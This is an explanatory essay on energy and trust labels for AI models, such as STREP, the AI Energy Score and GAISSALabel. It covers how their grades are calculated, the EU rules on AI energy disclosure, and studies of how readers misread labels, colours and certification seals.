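In STREP, short for "sustainable and trustworthy reporting", the reference is no longer mediocre. Fischer, Liebig and Morik (2024), in *Towards More Sustainable and Trustworthy Reporting in Machine Learning*, presented it as a framework with free software that produces labels. As Fischer's dissertation sets out the method, STREP compares each measurement with the best result that any tested model has achieved on the same task and hardware:

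- accuracy index = the model's accuracy / the highest accuracy
- energy index = the lowest energy use / the model's energy use

An index of 0.8 always means 80% of the best known result. The software then multiplies each index by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to 1:

score = w₁ × index₁ + w₂ × index₂ + …

The dissertation includes labels for three well-known models that classify photographs. The table applies the formulas to their measured accuracy and energy use, assuming that no other models have been tested and that only these two properties count. Energy is in milliwatt-seconds per batch of images.

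| Model | Accuracy | Energy | Accuracy index | Energy index | Score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB2 | 75.1% | 906 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| VGG16 | 67.0% | 749 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| MobileNetV3Small | 63.2% | 609 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

A model's letter depends on its rank. By default, the top 20% of models by score get an A, the next 20% a B, and so on down to E. A STREP letter is therefore relative in two ways, because the index depends on the best model tested and the letter depends on all the others.

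A label's figures also depend on the computer used for the test, so a label that left out the machine would be wrong for some users. MobileNetV3Small classified 63% of the photographs correctly on a large server, but only 41% on a desktop machine with an older version of the same software library. Fischer suspects that differences in the hardware or the library caused the gap.

### How weights choose the winner

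Either of two models can rank higher, depending on which reasonable weights are used. In an invented example, model X has an accuracy index of 0.9 and an energy index of 0.4. Model Y is less accurate but uses less energy, with 0.7 for accuracy and 0.8 for energy.

| Weights (accuracy, energy) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 | 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80 | 0.56 + 0.16 = 0.72 |

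Y ranks higher with equal weights, and X ranks higher with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The order changes when accuracy gets two-thirds of the weight. Whether accuracy should get 60% or 70% depends on what the model is for, so it can't be settled by measurement. A firm that sorts millions of routine emails might well prefer Y, while a laboratory that checks a few hundred scans would probably prefer X.

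STREP lets users set the weights themselves. This suits a tool for one buyer with one purpose, but it would not work for a public label, because two people could produce different grades for the same model, and a developer could choose weights that favour its own. Nutri-Score's committee avoids this by fixing the points for everyone.

The weighted sum also allows a trade that the care label ruled out. If accuracy is weighted heavily enough, Model X can get a good letter despite its heavy electricity use. The Dortmund group seems to have noticed that this is odd for a label that looks like the one on a fridge. Its latest design looks less like the EU label and takes its grade scale from Nutri-Score, to show that the letter covers more than energy. Even so, one of the 16 practitioners whom Fischer's team interviewed about the labels could not see how a value contributed to the overall score.

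A related tool, GAISSALabel, from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, gives models "energy" grades from A to E, with separate grades for training and inference (Duran, Castaño and colleagues, 2024). Each grade is a weighted average of several measures. The tool's repository held data on the training of 2,007 models from the hosting site Hugging Face. The training grade includes accuracy and number of downloads as well as energy and carbon emissions. Downloads count because reusing a model saves training another. Reuse does save energy overall, but it means a popular model can get a better grade than an obscure one that took the same electricity to train.

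GAISSALabel gives the people who run it a lot of discretion. A manager can add measures, change the calculation or alter the scale, which Duran and colleagues intend as a way to adapt to future standards. Users can enter the measurements by hand, so the label may be self-declared. If a figure is missing, the tool shows a question mark and leaves it out of the grade. This is better than guessing the figure, but it means a developer could improve a grade by withholding a bad result.

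### Stars for electricity alone

The AI Energy Score grades only electricity use, so it doesn't have to decide how much weight to give different measures. Hugging Face, the company behind the hosting site, launched it in February 2025 with the software company Salesforce, the AI developer Cohere and other partners. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025), the public ranking opened with 166 models across ten tasks, including writing text, summarising it and generating images. Each model gets one to five stars for a task.

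For each task, the AI Energy Score uses 1,000 queries from three existing datasets. A model answers them one at a time on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, and repeats the whole set ten times. The result is the chip's average energy use in watt-hours per 1,000 queries. This figure excludes the energy used by the computer's other parts, the network and the building's cooling. The project's documentation explains how to add these to estimate a total.

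These test conditions are strict but somewhat artificial, because commercial services usually process many queries at once to use the hardware more efficiently. The tested figure is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting an electricity bill. It is harder to say whether a query is a sensible unit for AI at all.

For text generation, the project sorts models into three classes by the hardware they need. Models with up to about 20 billion parameters fit on a single consumer graphics card, those with up to about 66 billion fit on one H100, and larger models need several H100s. The project awards stars by comparing each model only with others in its class, so, as with fridges, a large model with five stars may use more electricity than a small model with one.

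The rules for the fridge test limit the temperature inside, so a manufacturer cannot get a better class by building a fridge that barely cools. The AI Energy Score has no equivalent minimum standard for answers. Its documentation includes advice to users to consider accuracy as well, but a model that wrote only a few words of nonsense would use very little electricity and could receive five stars. Requiring a minimum score on each task would fix this without bringing back the weights.

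In December 2025 the project released a second version, which updated its text-generation ranking and added a task for reasoning, where a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. On average, models used about 30 times as much energy with reasoning as without it. Users can often switch reasoning on or off in the same model, so one star rating per model could mislead them badly. The label would need to show whether reasoning was on, much as a car's fuel figures distinguish town from motorway driving.

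The project's main gap is closed models, which developers do not let others download. The project can test an open model itself once somebody submits its name. The developer of a closed model has to run the test in a sealed software package on its own H100 chips, upload the records and sign a statement that they are accurate. The package checks the hardware, but otherwise the rating depends largely on the developer reporting accurately. At the launch, Salesforce disclosed scores for some of its own closed models. The model families that Hugging Face named, including LLaMa, Gemma and Mistral, were mainly open, and it listed testing the closed models "used by millions of users a day" as future work.

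### Why a star can disappear

About every six months, the project adds new models and recalculates the stars for all models. It does not retest the old models, so their watt-hours stay the same, but their stars can change because each model is rated relative to the others.

The documentation gives two conflicting rules for awarding stars. One divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands. The other gives five stars to the fifth of models that use the least energy and one star to the fifth that use the most. The two rules can produce very different ratings when one model uses far more energy than the rest. The table shows ten invented models under both rules, then again after adding five low-energy models that use between 0.5 and 2.5 watt-hours.

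| Watt-hours per 1,000 queries | Stars by equal energy bands | Stars by fifths of models | By fifths, after five newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Equal bands are each 20 watt-hours wide, so nine of the ten models get five stars. One of those nine, the model that uses 20 watt-hours, gets one star under the other rule. When the new models are added, the model that uses 6 watt-hours drops from three stars to two, although it hasn't changed.

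Equal bands can also raise a model's star rating. If someone submitted a model that used 1,001 watt-hours, each band would become 200 watt-hours wide, and the model that uses 101 would go from one star to five. Something similar happened in the Dortmund group's tests of plug-in chips for small computers. One chip could not run the model that scored best elsewhere, and Fischer found that the other models scored higher on that chip as a result.

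There is a decent case for grading models relative to each other. Fixed thresholds go out of date, as the EU's old fridge classes did, and AI hardware and software change faster than fridges. Any threshold set in early 2025 would probably be obsolete by now. If each grade covers a fifth of models, the top grade doesn't become crowded as models improve.

The drawback is that a star doesn't represent a fixed level of efficiency. If every model became ten times more efficient, their ratings would not change, and a fifth of models would get five stars even if all of them were wasteful. The label carries a date and a link to the current ranking, but this helps only readers who follow the link.

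Contracts and laws need a firmer measure than star ratings. The AI Energy Score documentation offers a sample contract clause under which a "material deviation" from the disclosed score may count as a breach. If "score" means stars, a supplier could break the contract because its competitors had improved. The documentation also suggests that lawmakers might require a minimum rating for heavily used models. Because each star level covers a fifth of models, a three-star minimum would always exclude about two models in five, however efficient they were. A contract or law can avoid both problems by specifying a number of watt-hours and the test conditions instead of stars, which are better suited to browsing.

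### Energy rules for AI in the EU

No EU law gives AI models an energy class. The law behind the fridge label is under revision, but for reasons unrelated to AI. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules for energy and tyre labels while still requiring sellers to show the labels, according to The Brussels Times' *Public invited to weigh in on EU energy and tyre labelling overhaul* (2026). Public comments closed on 15 October.

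The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to record the model's known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, with an exemption for most open-source ones. Developers must give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it, so buyers may not see the figure. Because of the exemption, the requirement applies mainly to closed models, while the AI Energy Score has had most success with open ones.

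The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. On 8 October 2026 she closed an inquiry into how the Commission handles the energy consumption of general-purpose AI models. She encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026), but this does not bind the Commission.

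The EU has gone further with the buildings where models run. *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water* (Holt, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the EU proposed a sustainability label for data centres, to be followed by minimum performance standards. This is closer to the energy label on a fridge, since a data centre is a physical thing with an electricity meter. But the label would grade the building, and an efficient building can run a wasteful model. A customer choosing between two chatbots would also need to know how much electricity each one uses for the same work.

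## What readers assume from using food and appliance labels

Designers of AI labels copy food and energy labels partly so that readers won't have to learn a new format. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out that a food label supports informed choice "without requiring domain expertise", and they want an AI label to do the same. In Europe, a design that resembles the energy label would be familiar to most consumers. *EU-Energielabel* (2023), a press release from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, cites a 2019 EU survey in which 93% of consumers knew the label and 79% took it into account when buying an appliance.

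When a new label looks like a familiar one, readers bring assumptions from the old label to the new one, which saves them effort if the assumptions still hold and misleads them if they don't. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a proposal for explaining the risks and benefits of AI to the public, describes labels that borrow a familiar design as metaphors, which designers use to shape what users expect. For example, the Open Ethics Label borrows the design of the energy label, but it covers an AI service's data sources and algorithms rather than its electricity use.

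### Five assumptions from the supermarket and the appliance shop

A shopper used to coloured grades will probably assume that green means "good for me". On food this is roughly right for people with ordinary dietary needs, but wheat bread with a dark green Nutri-Score is still unsafe for someone with coeliac disease. On a fridge, green means efficient for its size, which suits buyers who already know what size they need. The assumption is less safe for AI, because buyers want different things from a model, and the AI Energy Score could give five stars to one that uses little energy but gives poor answers. People also apply a grade to qualities it doesn't measure. *Evaluating the multi-faceted effect of concurrent front-of-pack nutrition and ecolabels* describes two online studies, with 996 and 1,080 participants, in which a food's Nutri-Score changed how sustainable people thought the food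 was.

Readers may also assume that an A means the same in every shop and every year. Published rules fix the grade boundaries for fridges and food, so a rival's new product cannot change the letter on an old one. For these labels, the assumption fails only when officials revise the rules, as they did for fridges in 2021. It fails routinely for STREP and the AI Energy Score, because both grade each model against the others. ImpactBench is in between, because a model's pass rate doesn't depend on its rivals but readers can't look up what pass rate earns a B.

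An official-looking label suggests to readers that a public body is behind it. For food and appliances that is mostly right, since the FDA writes the rules for the Nutrition Facts panel and the European Commission writes those for the fridge label. But these bodies vouch only for the method, and manufacturers supply the figures. No public body sets the rules for any of the AI labels described so far. Twilio wrote the format and contents of its panel, Hugging Face and its partners run the AI Energy Score, and university researchers lead ImpactBench and STREP. A university may be more neutral than Twilio, but it can't take a product off the market for a false figure.

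The conditions used to test a product for its label never quite match its use at home. The EU's fridge tests don't include a family opening and closing the door, and few people eat exactly one serving of cereal. But someone who eats two servings gets twice the sugar, so readers can correct the figure by multiplying. A factory can't make a similar correction if it buys a classifier that did well on a standard photograph collection and uses it on scratched metal parts, where its accuracy could be almost anything. ImpactBench's pass rates are also hard to translate to ordinary use, because its simulated users try to provoke failures, unlike most real users.

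A tidy panel can also lead readers to assume that nothing important is missing. Food and appliance labels leave out plenty, but shoppers can find much of it nearby. The price is on the shelf, the ingredients are elsewhere on the packet, and they can open a fridge to see how the shelves are arranged. Twilio's panel leaves out how often a chatbot is wrong, and a buyer can't look inside the chatbot to find out. The AI Energy Score covers only electricity.

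Readers could make any of these assumptions, but only research with readers can show which ones they do make.

### Sixteen practitioners and two labels

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 practitioners about two prototype labels for image classifiers (models that sort photographs into categories). The researchers had made both labels with STREP. The participants included software developers, researchers, a maintenance manager, a start-up's chief executive and a student. By their own assessment, one was a beginner, four used AI services, eight had trained simple models and three were experts.

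In the later conference version of the study, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues show what the two labels contained.

| Line on the label | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Robustness | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Power draw per inference | 0.61 watt-seconds | 1.64 watt-seconds |
| Running time per inference | 1.29 seconds | 2.35 seconds |

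Each model does better on two of the four measures. But a reader who took the A to mean "better at recognising photographs" would choose the model that makes about twice as many mistakes.

Each interview began with the participant's work and its difficulties. The interviewers then showed the MobileNetV3Small label, asked for first impressions, and showed the other label for comparison. Next they showed other kinds of report on AI models, including a research paper, a model card and a blog article, and they ended with a discussion of trust. The researchers tagged 1,130 passages in the transcripts with 136 codes, which are short descriptions of a topic. Counts refer to passages, so a count of 20 may come from far fewer than 20 people.

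Participants generally liked the labels. More than 50 remarks described how labels could help with decisions, and 20 described how they could help people explain models to each other. A 20-year-old software developer said the label "looks like I'm looking for a washing machine at the store" and called it very consumer-friendly, provided its information was true. Later in the interview, he said that people who knew nothing about AI probably wouldn't understand it and that it was interesting only for developers. He was probably reacting to the design at first and to the contents later. The start-up's chief executive said that anyone familiar with the label would no longer need to read the sources, but he doubted that he could rely on it and preferred to test models himself.

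The labels' contents often confused participants. The researchers counted 20 passages expressing confusion about the compound grade, 18 about robustness, 15 about accuracy and 14 about the colours and the relative scoring behind them. Another 12 concerned the model itself or the photograph collection used to test it. One expert asked how much accuracy and power draw counted towards the compound grade. A cloud engineer asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Several participants didn't notice that the small icons were coloured until they saw the second label.

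On these labels, robustness means how well a classifier copes with deliberately altered images. One participant, who used AI services but did not train models, took it to mean "that the model hallucinates very little". Chatbots hallucinate when they make up facts, which a classifier that only picks a category cannot do. The participant carried this assumption over from chatbots, not from food or appliance labels, so making the labels look less like fridge labels would not prevent such mistakes.

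Readers might understand a model's accuracy more easily if the label gave it as a count instead of a percentage. *Impact Assessment Card* cites research in which people who struggle with numbers understood risks better as "3 out of 10" than as 30%. In this format, the label with the A would show that the model gets about 37 photographs in 100 wrong.

The participants disagreed about who should issue such labels. Many wanted a central, official or independent authority but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried about bias. The student thought an authority could take bribes, and a man who managed an analytics platform recalled that companies had gamed organic food labels. One developer wanted users to certify AI democratically. The developer who had mentioned washing machines wanted a central body, so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". A data scientist said that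 a university stamp would make a label seem more trustworthy. When asked, these participants did not assume that a public body backed the label, though a shopper who isn't asked might still assume it.

Some participants also liked being able to change how much each factor counted towards the grade, which people don't expect to do with a fridge label. A development engineer imagined finding out what his boss wanted, setting the weights to match and then producing the label. Fischer and colleagues warn that this flexibility could let people hide unwelcome trade-offs and make a model look greener than it is.

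When participants described what they needed from AI in general, 15 comments concerned the quality of a model's predictions, and hardly any concerned its use of resources. When they saw the labels, they mentioned energy and accuracy 20 times each. Fischer and colleagues conclude that a label can nudge people towards whatever it displays. That is plausible, but the interviewers had also asked participants to rate the importance of each property shown, including energy, so some of the increase in comments about energy came from people answering that question.

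### Habit or unclear contents?

Fischer and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Participants volunteered after seeing a public call that pictured a label, so people with no interest in labels probably stayed away. No complete novices applied, and five participants had worked with at least one of the researchers before. The interviewers were also presenting their own group's labels, which may have made participants more polite about them. The researchers also warn that the labels' resemblance to energy labels and Nutri-Score may have influenced the answers.

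That warning is about assumptions people carry over from appliance labels, which the study can't measure because every participant saw the same design and nobody saw the figures in a plain table. Someone might have misunderstood the colours because they were used to appliance labels, or because this label didn't explain its relative scoring.

A European reader might well take STREP's single large letter for an energy grade, although it combines several properties. The choice of models could have hidden this mistake from the interviewers, because the model with the A also used much less energy than the model with the C. A participant who misread the letter would still have picked the more efficient model.

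An experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers would show the same figures to two random groups, one in a familiar design and the other in an unfamiliar one, and ask both the same factual questions, such as who issued the label and whether a better rival could change the grade. More errors with the familiar design would be evidence of carry-over. If errors were equally common with both designs, that would suggest the contents were the cause.

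Fischer and colleagues call for large-scale studies and tests in real settings. They cite two studies of AI seals, and only one found that a seal increased trust. Even a clear increase in trust would not show that people understood the seal.

### Mistaking efficiency for low consumption

Researchers know more about how people misread food and appliance labels than about how they misread AI labels, because they can check people's answers against the legal definition of a grade. One well-documented mistake, which psychologists call the energy-efficiency fallacy, is to judge how much electricity an appliance uses by its efficiency grade.

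To see how it can raise a household's electricity use, take two invented fridge-freezers. Both stand free, have two doors and defrost the freezer automatically, and the EU formula gives them these grades:

| | Small appliance | Large appliance |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food and freezer volume | 100 + 50 litres | 400 + 200 litres |
| Standard consumption for that size | 198.5 kWh a year | 332.8 kWh a year |
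| Actual consumption | 165 kWh a year | 210 kWh a year |
| Energy efficiency index | 165 / 198.5 = 83.1% | 210 / 332.8 = 63.1% |
| Class | E | C |

The large appliance is rated two classes better but uses 45 kWh (27%) more electricity a year. At an assumed price of €0.30 per kWh, it costs €13.50 more a year. Both grades are correct, because the large appliance is much more efficient for its size. It should suit someone who needs 600 litres, but someone who could manage with 150 litres and buys it for its better grade will use more electricity. *Consumers' conflicting aspirations*, from the market research company GfK, describes the same mistake among people who replace an A-rated appliance with a larger A++ one and expect to use less energy.

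*Desired and Undesired Effects of Energy Labels* (Waechter, Sütterlin and Siegrist, 2015) used an eye tracker to find out which figures people look at. The 117 participants, from German-speaking Switzerland, each chose one of four freezers and one of four televisions on a screen. Some saw only a table of product information, including the efficiency class and electricity consumption, while others saw the same table with the EU labels added. In each group, some chose for themselves and others chose for a person who wanted to use as little energy as possible.

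For someone trying to save energy, the consumption figure is what matters. Participants given that task looked at it more often than at the efficiency class when there were no labels, but looked at both equally often when there were. Participants choosing for themselves looked at both equally often without the labels and at the class more often with them. People also looked longer at the consumption figure each time, which Waechter and colleagues interpret as a sign that it was harder to understand.

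The labels increased attention to energy information, but people who saw them did not choose the lowest-consuming product more often. Both this increase and the shift of attention towards the efficiency class were clearer for televisions than for freezers. The study tracked eye movements, which don't show what people believed, and it offered only four products to choose from, so it couldn't measure how often the fallacy leads to a worse purchase.

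An experiment by Stefan Kolb, a master's student at FAU, tested choices more directly. In each pair of appliances, one had the better efficiency class and the other used less electricity. According to FAU, 39% of people who saw the EU label chose the one that used less. Some of the rest may have preferred the other appliance. Clearer evidence of misreading comes from the people Kolb told to save energy. More than a third of those who saw the EU label still chose the appliance that used more. When he used the colours for consumption and printed the class as a plain letter, only 4% did. This is a single student project, but the difference is large.

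People can misread a label while feeling that they understand it. In the UK government's *Exploring the effect of energy labels on consumer shopping decisions*, many participants said they found the kWh figure confusing but understood the A to G rating and its colours. Interviewees also used efficiency information as a rough guide to running costs, which is reliable only when the appliances are of similar size.

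Readers could easily make the same mistake with the AI Energy Score, because its stars are also adjusted for model size. Anyone who wants a low bill needs the watt-hours, the kind of figure that the British participants found confusing. Size is also harder to judge for a model than for a fridge, because a chatbot looks the same on screen whatever size of model runs behind it.

### When A+ was third best

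Readers seem to have relied on habit with the energy label too. Under the old scale, which ran from A+++ to D, A+ was only the third-best class. It is the top mark in many schools, though, and *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label* (2021) raises the possibility that consumers mistook A+ appliances for some of the most efficient available.

Skog, Marsh and Sörqvist (2026), in *Which Energy Label Did That Appliance Have Again?*, tested how well people remember appliances' energy classes. In the first of two experiments, 108 people in Britain rated how environmentally friendly seven household appliances were, each shown beside a randomly chosen class. Half the participants saw the old scale, and half saw the A to G scale that replaced it. After a minute of arithmetic, they had to recall, without warning, which class had gone with which appliance.

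In both experiments, people rated all the A+ classes as environmentally friendly. They remembered the old classes less accurately than the new ones and with larger errors, sometimes recalling a poor performer as highly efficient. Skog and colleagues attribute this to people confusing classes they see as similar. The instructions in the first experiment had shown everyone the full scale in order, with its best and worst classes marked, so explaining a scale once may not be enough to make people treat its steps as different.

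The return to an A to G scale made the steps more distinct but also changed what the letters meant. Skog and colleagues cite earlier research in which products seemed more environmentally friendly on the old scale than on the new one. Shoppers had to relearn the letters for fridges once, in 2021, but a model's AI Energy Score stars can change every six months.

ImpactBench's label uses school marks such as B- and C+. Claude Sonnet 5's C+ summarises a set of stress tests and doesn't show whether the model is suitable for a child. A parent used to school reports could easily think that it does, because a C+ there usually means that the pupil has passed.

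## How the look of a label changes judgement

The look of a label can sway even people who read it correctly. Readers may judge the same product differently if its label is green rather than red, or if it looks like a government form, even when the figures are identical.

### Information, attention and appearance

Suppose a company adds energy figures and a coloured badge to the menu where customers choose a chatbot. The label can affect their choices through information, attention or appearance. Some customers learn that one model uses a tenth of the electricity of another, and choose it for that reason. Others already knew that models differ but weren't thinking about electricity until they saw the label. A few see a green badge, form a good impression and never read the figure.

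Advocates hope labels will work by informing buyers, and there is a lot that AI buyers don't know. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* starts from the problem that an AI system can seem highly accurate and still have defects that users can't check. In this 2026 experiment with a simulated market for AI products, even partial disclosure could improve people's decisions.

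A label's effect on attention is more mixed. Fischer and colleagues' interviewees talked much more about energy after seeing a label that displayed it. That helps a buyer who had forgotten about electricity, but a label that omits accuracy can also make buyers forget about accuracy. The effect of appearance is the most worrying of the three, because a green badge makes the same impression whether or not the figures beside it are true.

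In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo described two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. People either weigh what the message contains (the central route) or rely on a quick cue, such as the speaker's title or the look of the document (the peripheral route). They tend to take the peripheral route when they lack time, knowledge or motivation, which probably describes most people choosing a chatbot. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, treats certifications and model labels as peripheral cues that people can process with hardly any effort.

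Relying on a cue can be sensible. Someone who can't inspect a gas boiler does well to look for the inspector's mark, but the mark becomes unreliable when a company can copy it without having the boiler inspected.

Labels can also produce a halo effect, the tendency to judge unrelated qualities of a person or product as better because one quality looks good. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after noticing that officers who rated a soldier highly on one trait tended to rate him highly on the rest. Similarly, a Nutri-Score can change how sustainable people think a food is. An AI label would have this effect if five stars for electricity use made a model seem safer or more truthful.

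### The green candy bar

Colour is the easiest part of a label to test because a researcher can change it without changing the figures. Jonathon Schuldt, a communication researcher at Cornell University, did this with calorie labels. HuffPost traces the idea to a green front-of-pack calorie label that the chocolate maker Mars introduced in 2010.

Schuldt asked 93 university students to imagine that they were hungry and saw a candy bar while waiting at a grocery checkout (reported in Medical Xpress, 2013). The students were randomly shown a bar with either a green or a red calorie label. Both labels listed the same number of calories, but students who saw the green label thought the bar was healthier than those who saw the red one did.

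That result alone can't show whether green raised the rating or red lowered it, so in a second experiment Schuldt compared green with white. People who placed little value on healthy eating rated the two bars about equally. Those who valued it most gave the bar an average healthfulness score of 4.20 with the white label and 5.39 with the green one, according to Bottom Line. This suggests that people don't always read carefully about the things they care about.

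The students may have taken the colour as information about the calories. On traffic-light food labels, green means that a product is low in something, so a shopper who sees a calorie count in green could reasonably infer that the number is low for a candy bar. That information was false, since the same number also appeared in red. The students were also only imagining a purchase, and rating a product as healthier doesn't mean they would buy it.

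If Schuldt's second result carries over to AI labels, readers who already care about the environment are the most likely to take an energy grade shown in green as approval of the model as a whole.

### An energy letter in a chatbot menu

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me*, Klesel and Messer (2026) put an energy grade based on the EU energy label on a chatbot and recorded what people chose. They recruited 365 people in Britain, partly because British consumers know the EU label. Each participant had to choose between two AI models, then plan a seven-day holiday for two on a £2,000 budget with the chosen model's help.

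Both models had the invented name GREGALE. One had five stars out of five for performance and the other had three. A control group of 192 people saw only the stars. The other 173 participants also saw an energy efficiency letter in the style of the EU label, F for the five-star model and B for the three-star model. Everyone had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds before choosing. The researchers ran both options on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, without telling the participants.

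In the control group, 9 people (4.7%) chose the three-star model, compared with 68 people (39.3%) in the group that saw the letters. The share choosing it was therefore about eight times as high. The odds, meaning the number who chose it divided by the number who didn't, were about 13 times as high, at 68/105 compared with 9/183. Klesel and Messer estimate this odds ratio at 12.89 after accounting for environmental attitudes.

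The effect is large, but it is weak evidence that the label's look matters. For the control group, the two models differed only in their stars, so there was no reason to choose the three-star one. The letters provided a reason. A plain line of text such as "uses much less electricity" might have persuaded as many people, but Klesel and Messer did not test one. The letters had more effect on people with stronger environmental attitudes, as one would expect if participants were using the information.

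The setting also made a large effect more likely. Nobody's health or money depended on the holiday plan, and during the 30-second wait people had little to look at except the stars and the letters. Someone using a chatbot to finish a tax return might not notice a letter, or might decide that saving electricity mattered less than getting the return right. Klesel and Messer themselves expect a smaller effect in ordinary use.

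### Did the green choice spoil the holiday?

After planning the holiday, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the medians for the 173 people who had seen the letters. A token is a word or part of a word.

| | Chose five stars, energy F | Chose three stars, energy B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 105 | 68 |
| Satisfaction | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Perceived quality | 5.33 | 5.00 |
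| Number of prompts | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Average tokens per prompt | 1,228.50 | 1,220.46 |

The differences in satisfaction and quality were statistically significant. Klesel and Messer call them a placebo effect, meaning that people experienced the model as weaker because they expected it to be. The explanation is attractive because everyone used the same model, so a real difference in ability can't account for the ratings.

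Another explanation is also possible. Klesel and Messer randomly assigned who saw the letters, but participants chose which model to use. The 68 people who gave up two stars to save electricity may have differed from the other 105 in many ways, including how generously they rate things. The researchers compared only people who had seen the letters to reduce this problem, but it remained because those people had still chosen their own model.

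A fairer comparison would be between everyone who saw the letters and everyone who didn't, since those two groups differed only by chance. If the letters moved 35 people in 100 to the three-star model, and each was two-thirds of a point less satisfied as a result, the group's average satisfaction would fall by only about 0.23 points. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could make this comparison.

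Even if expectations did lower the ratings, the stars are a more likely cause than the energy letter. Three stars mark a model as a weaker product, whereas a B for energy doesn't measure the quality of its answers. Only nine people in the control group chose the three-star model, too few to show which label was responsible. Klesel and Messer acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the stars from that of the letters. Doing so would require randomly assigning people to a model, with every combination of three or five stars and a B, an F or no letter. If satisfaction varied with the stars regardless of the letter, that would be evidence that the energy label was not the cause.

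The researchers had also expected people who chose the greener model to use it more, because of moral licensing, the theory that a good deed makes people feel entitled to a lapse. They found no clear difference in use, but the test was weak. They calculated that it had about a 12% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they saw in tokens per prompt, and a 5% chance of detecting the one they saw in the number of prompts.

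### Seals of trust

A seal gives readers little information beyond the mark itself and who issued it. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether seals for AI raise trust.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. Participants each chose one serious use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one minor use, such as music recommendations, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI in each. After being introduced to the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss seal for digital services, they gave new ratings for an AI that had earned it. Average trust rose from 49.37 to 58.49 for the serious uses and from 66.72 to 73.29 for the minor ones.

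The study had no comparison group that gave two ratings without seeing a seal. Between the ratings, participants also answered questions about how important the seal's criteria were and whether a seal would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. By the second round they could easily have guessed what the researchers were looking for, and they may have raised their ratings partly to be polite.

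The increase could also be partly a halo effect, with people taking the label as a sign of qualities it doesn't cover. The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, but people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed that accuracy was missing, and some feared that the seal could lead to "blind trust". A hospital patient has good reason to want secure data, but data security doesn't make a diagnosis correct. The survey measured trust in general, so it can't show whether people took the label as a sign of accuracy.

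In the interviews, 11 of 12 people roughly understood what "security" covered, but only two had expected "fair user interaction" to mean what it did. One participant dismissed the criteria as "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah."

*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, but trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. These participants may have extended their trust in the institution to the system, although people who trust institutions may also be more willing to trust AI. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

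*Formal verification for robo-advisors* describes an idea from earlier research that might reconcile the two findings. The idea is that a label raises trust only below some level of trustworthiness. Scharowski's figures fit this loosely, since trust rose more for the serious uses, where it had started lower. But that could also be because ratings that start high on a 100-point scale have less room to rise.

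More recent experiments use random groups. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to judge applications. Those who saw a seal trusted the system more and were more willing to use it, and a seal that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a seal without the list. The third experiment, with a sample chosen to represent the British population, added other systems, including one that recommends music. The seal raised trust by 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, with no clear difference between serious and minor uses.

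This is better evidence than a before-and-after survey, and it favours Scharowski's answer. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the seal's look, because participants also read an explanation. In the third experiment, those shown the seal read that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria proposed by a European Commission expert group. The comparison group read that their system had not received a certification label. This information would give anyone a sensible reason to trust the first system more, even if the seal had been plain text.

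In the same experiment, people who had seen a certified system also trusted an uncertified one less. If only some companies joined a voluntary scheme, that loss of trust could drive buyers away from the rest, including honest small developers that couldn't afford an audit.

### From opinion to reliance

The trust that a certification label adds before use may not last. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of a research paper, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, they trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one, with average ratings of 3.53 and 3.19. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and a system that performed badly disappointed them more if it was certified. Users corrected their first impression only because they could see the mistakes,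 and some mistakes, such as a wrong legal citation, might go unnoticed for months.

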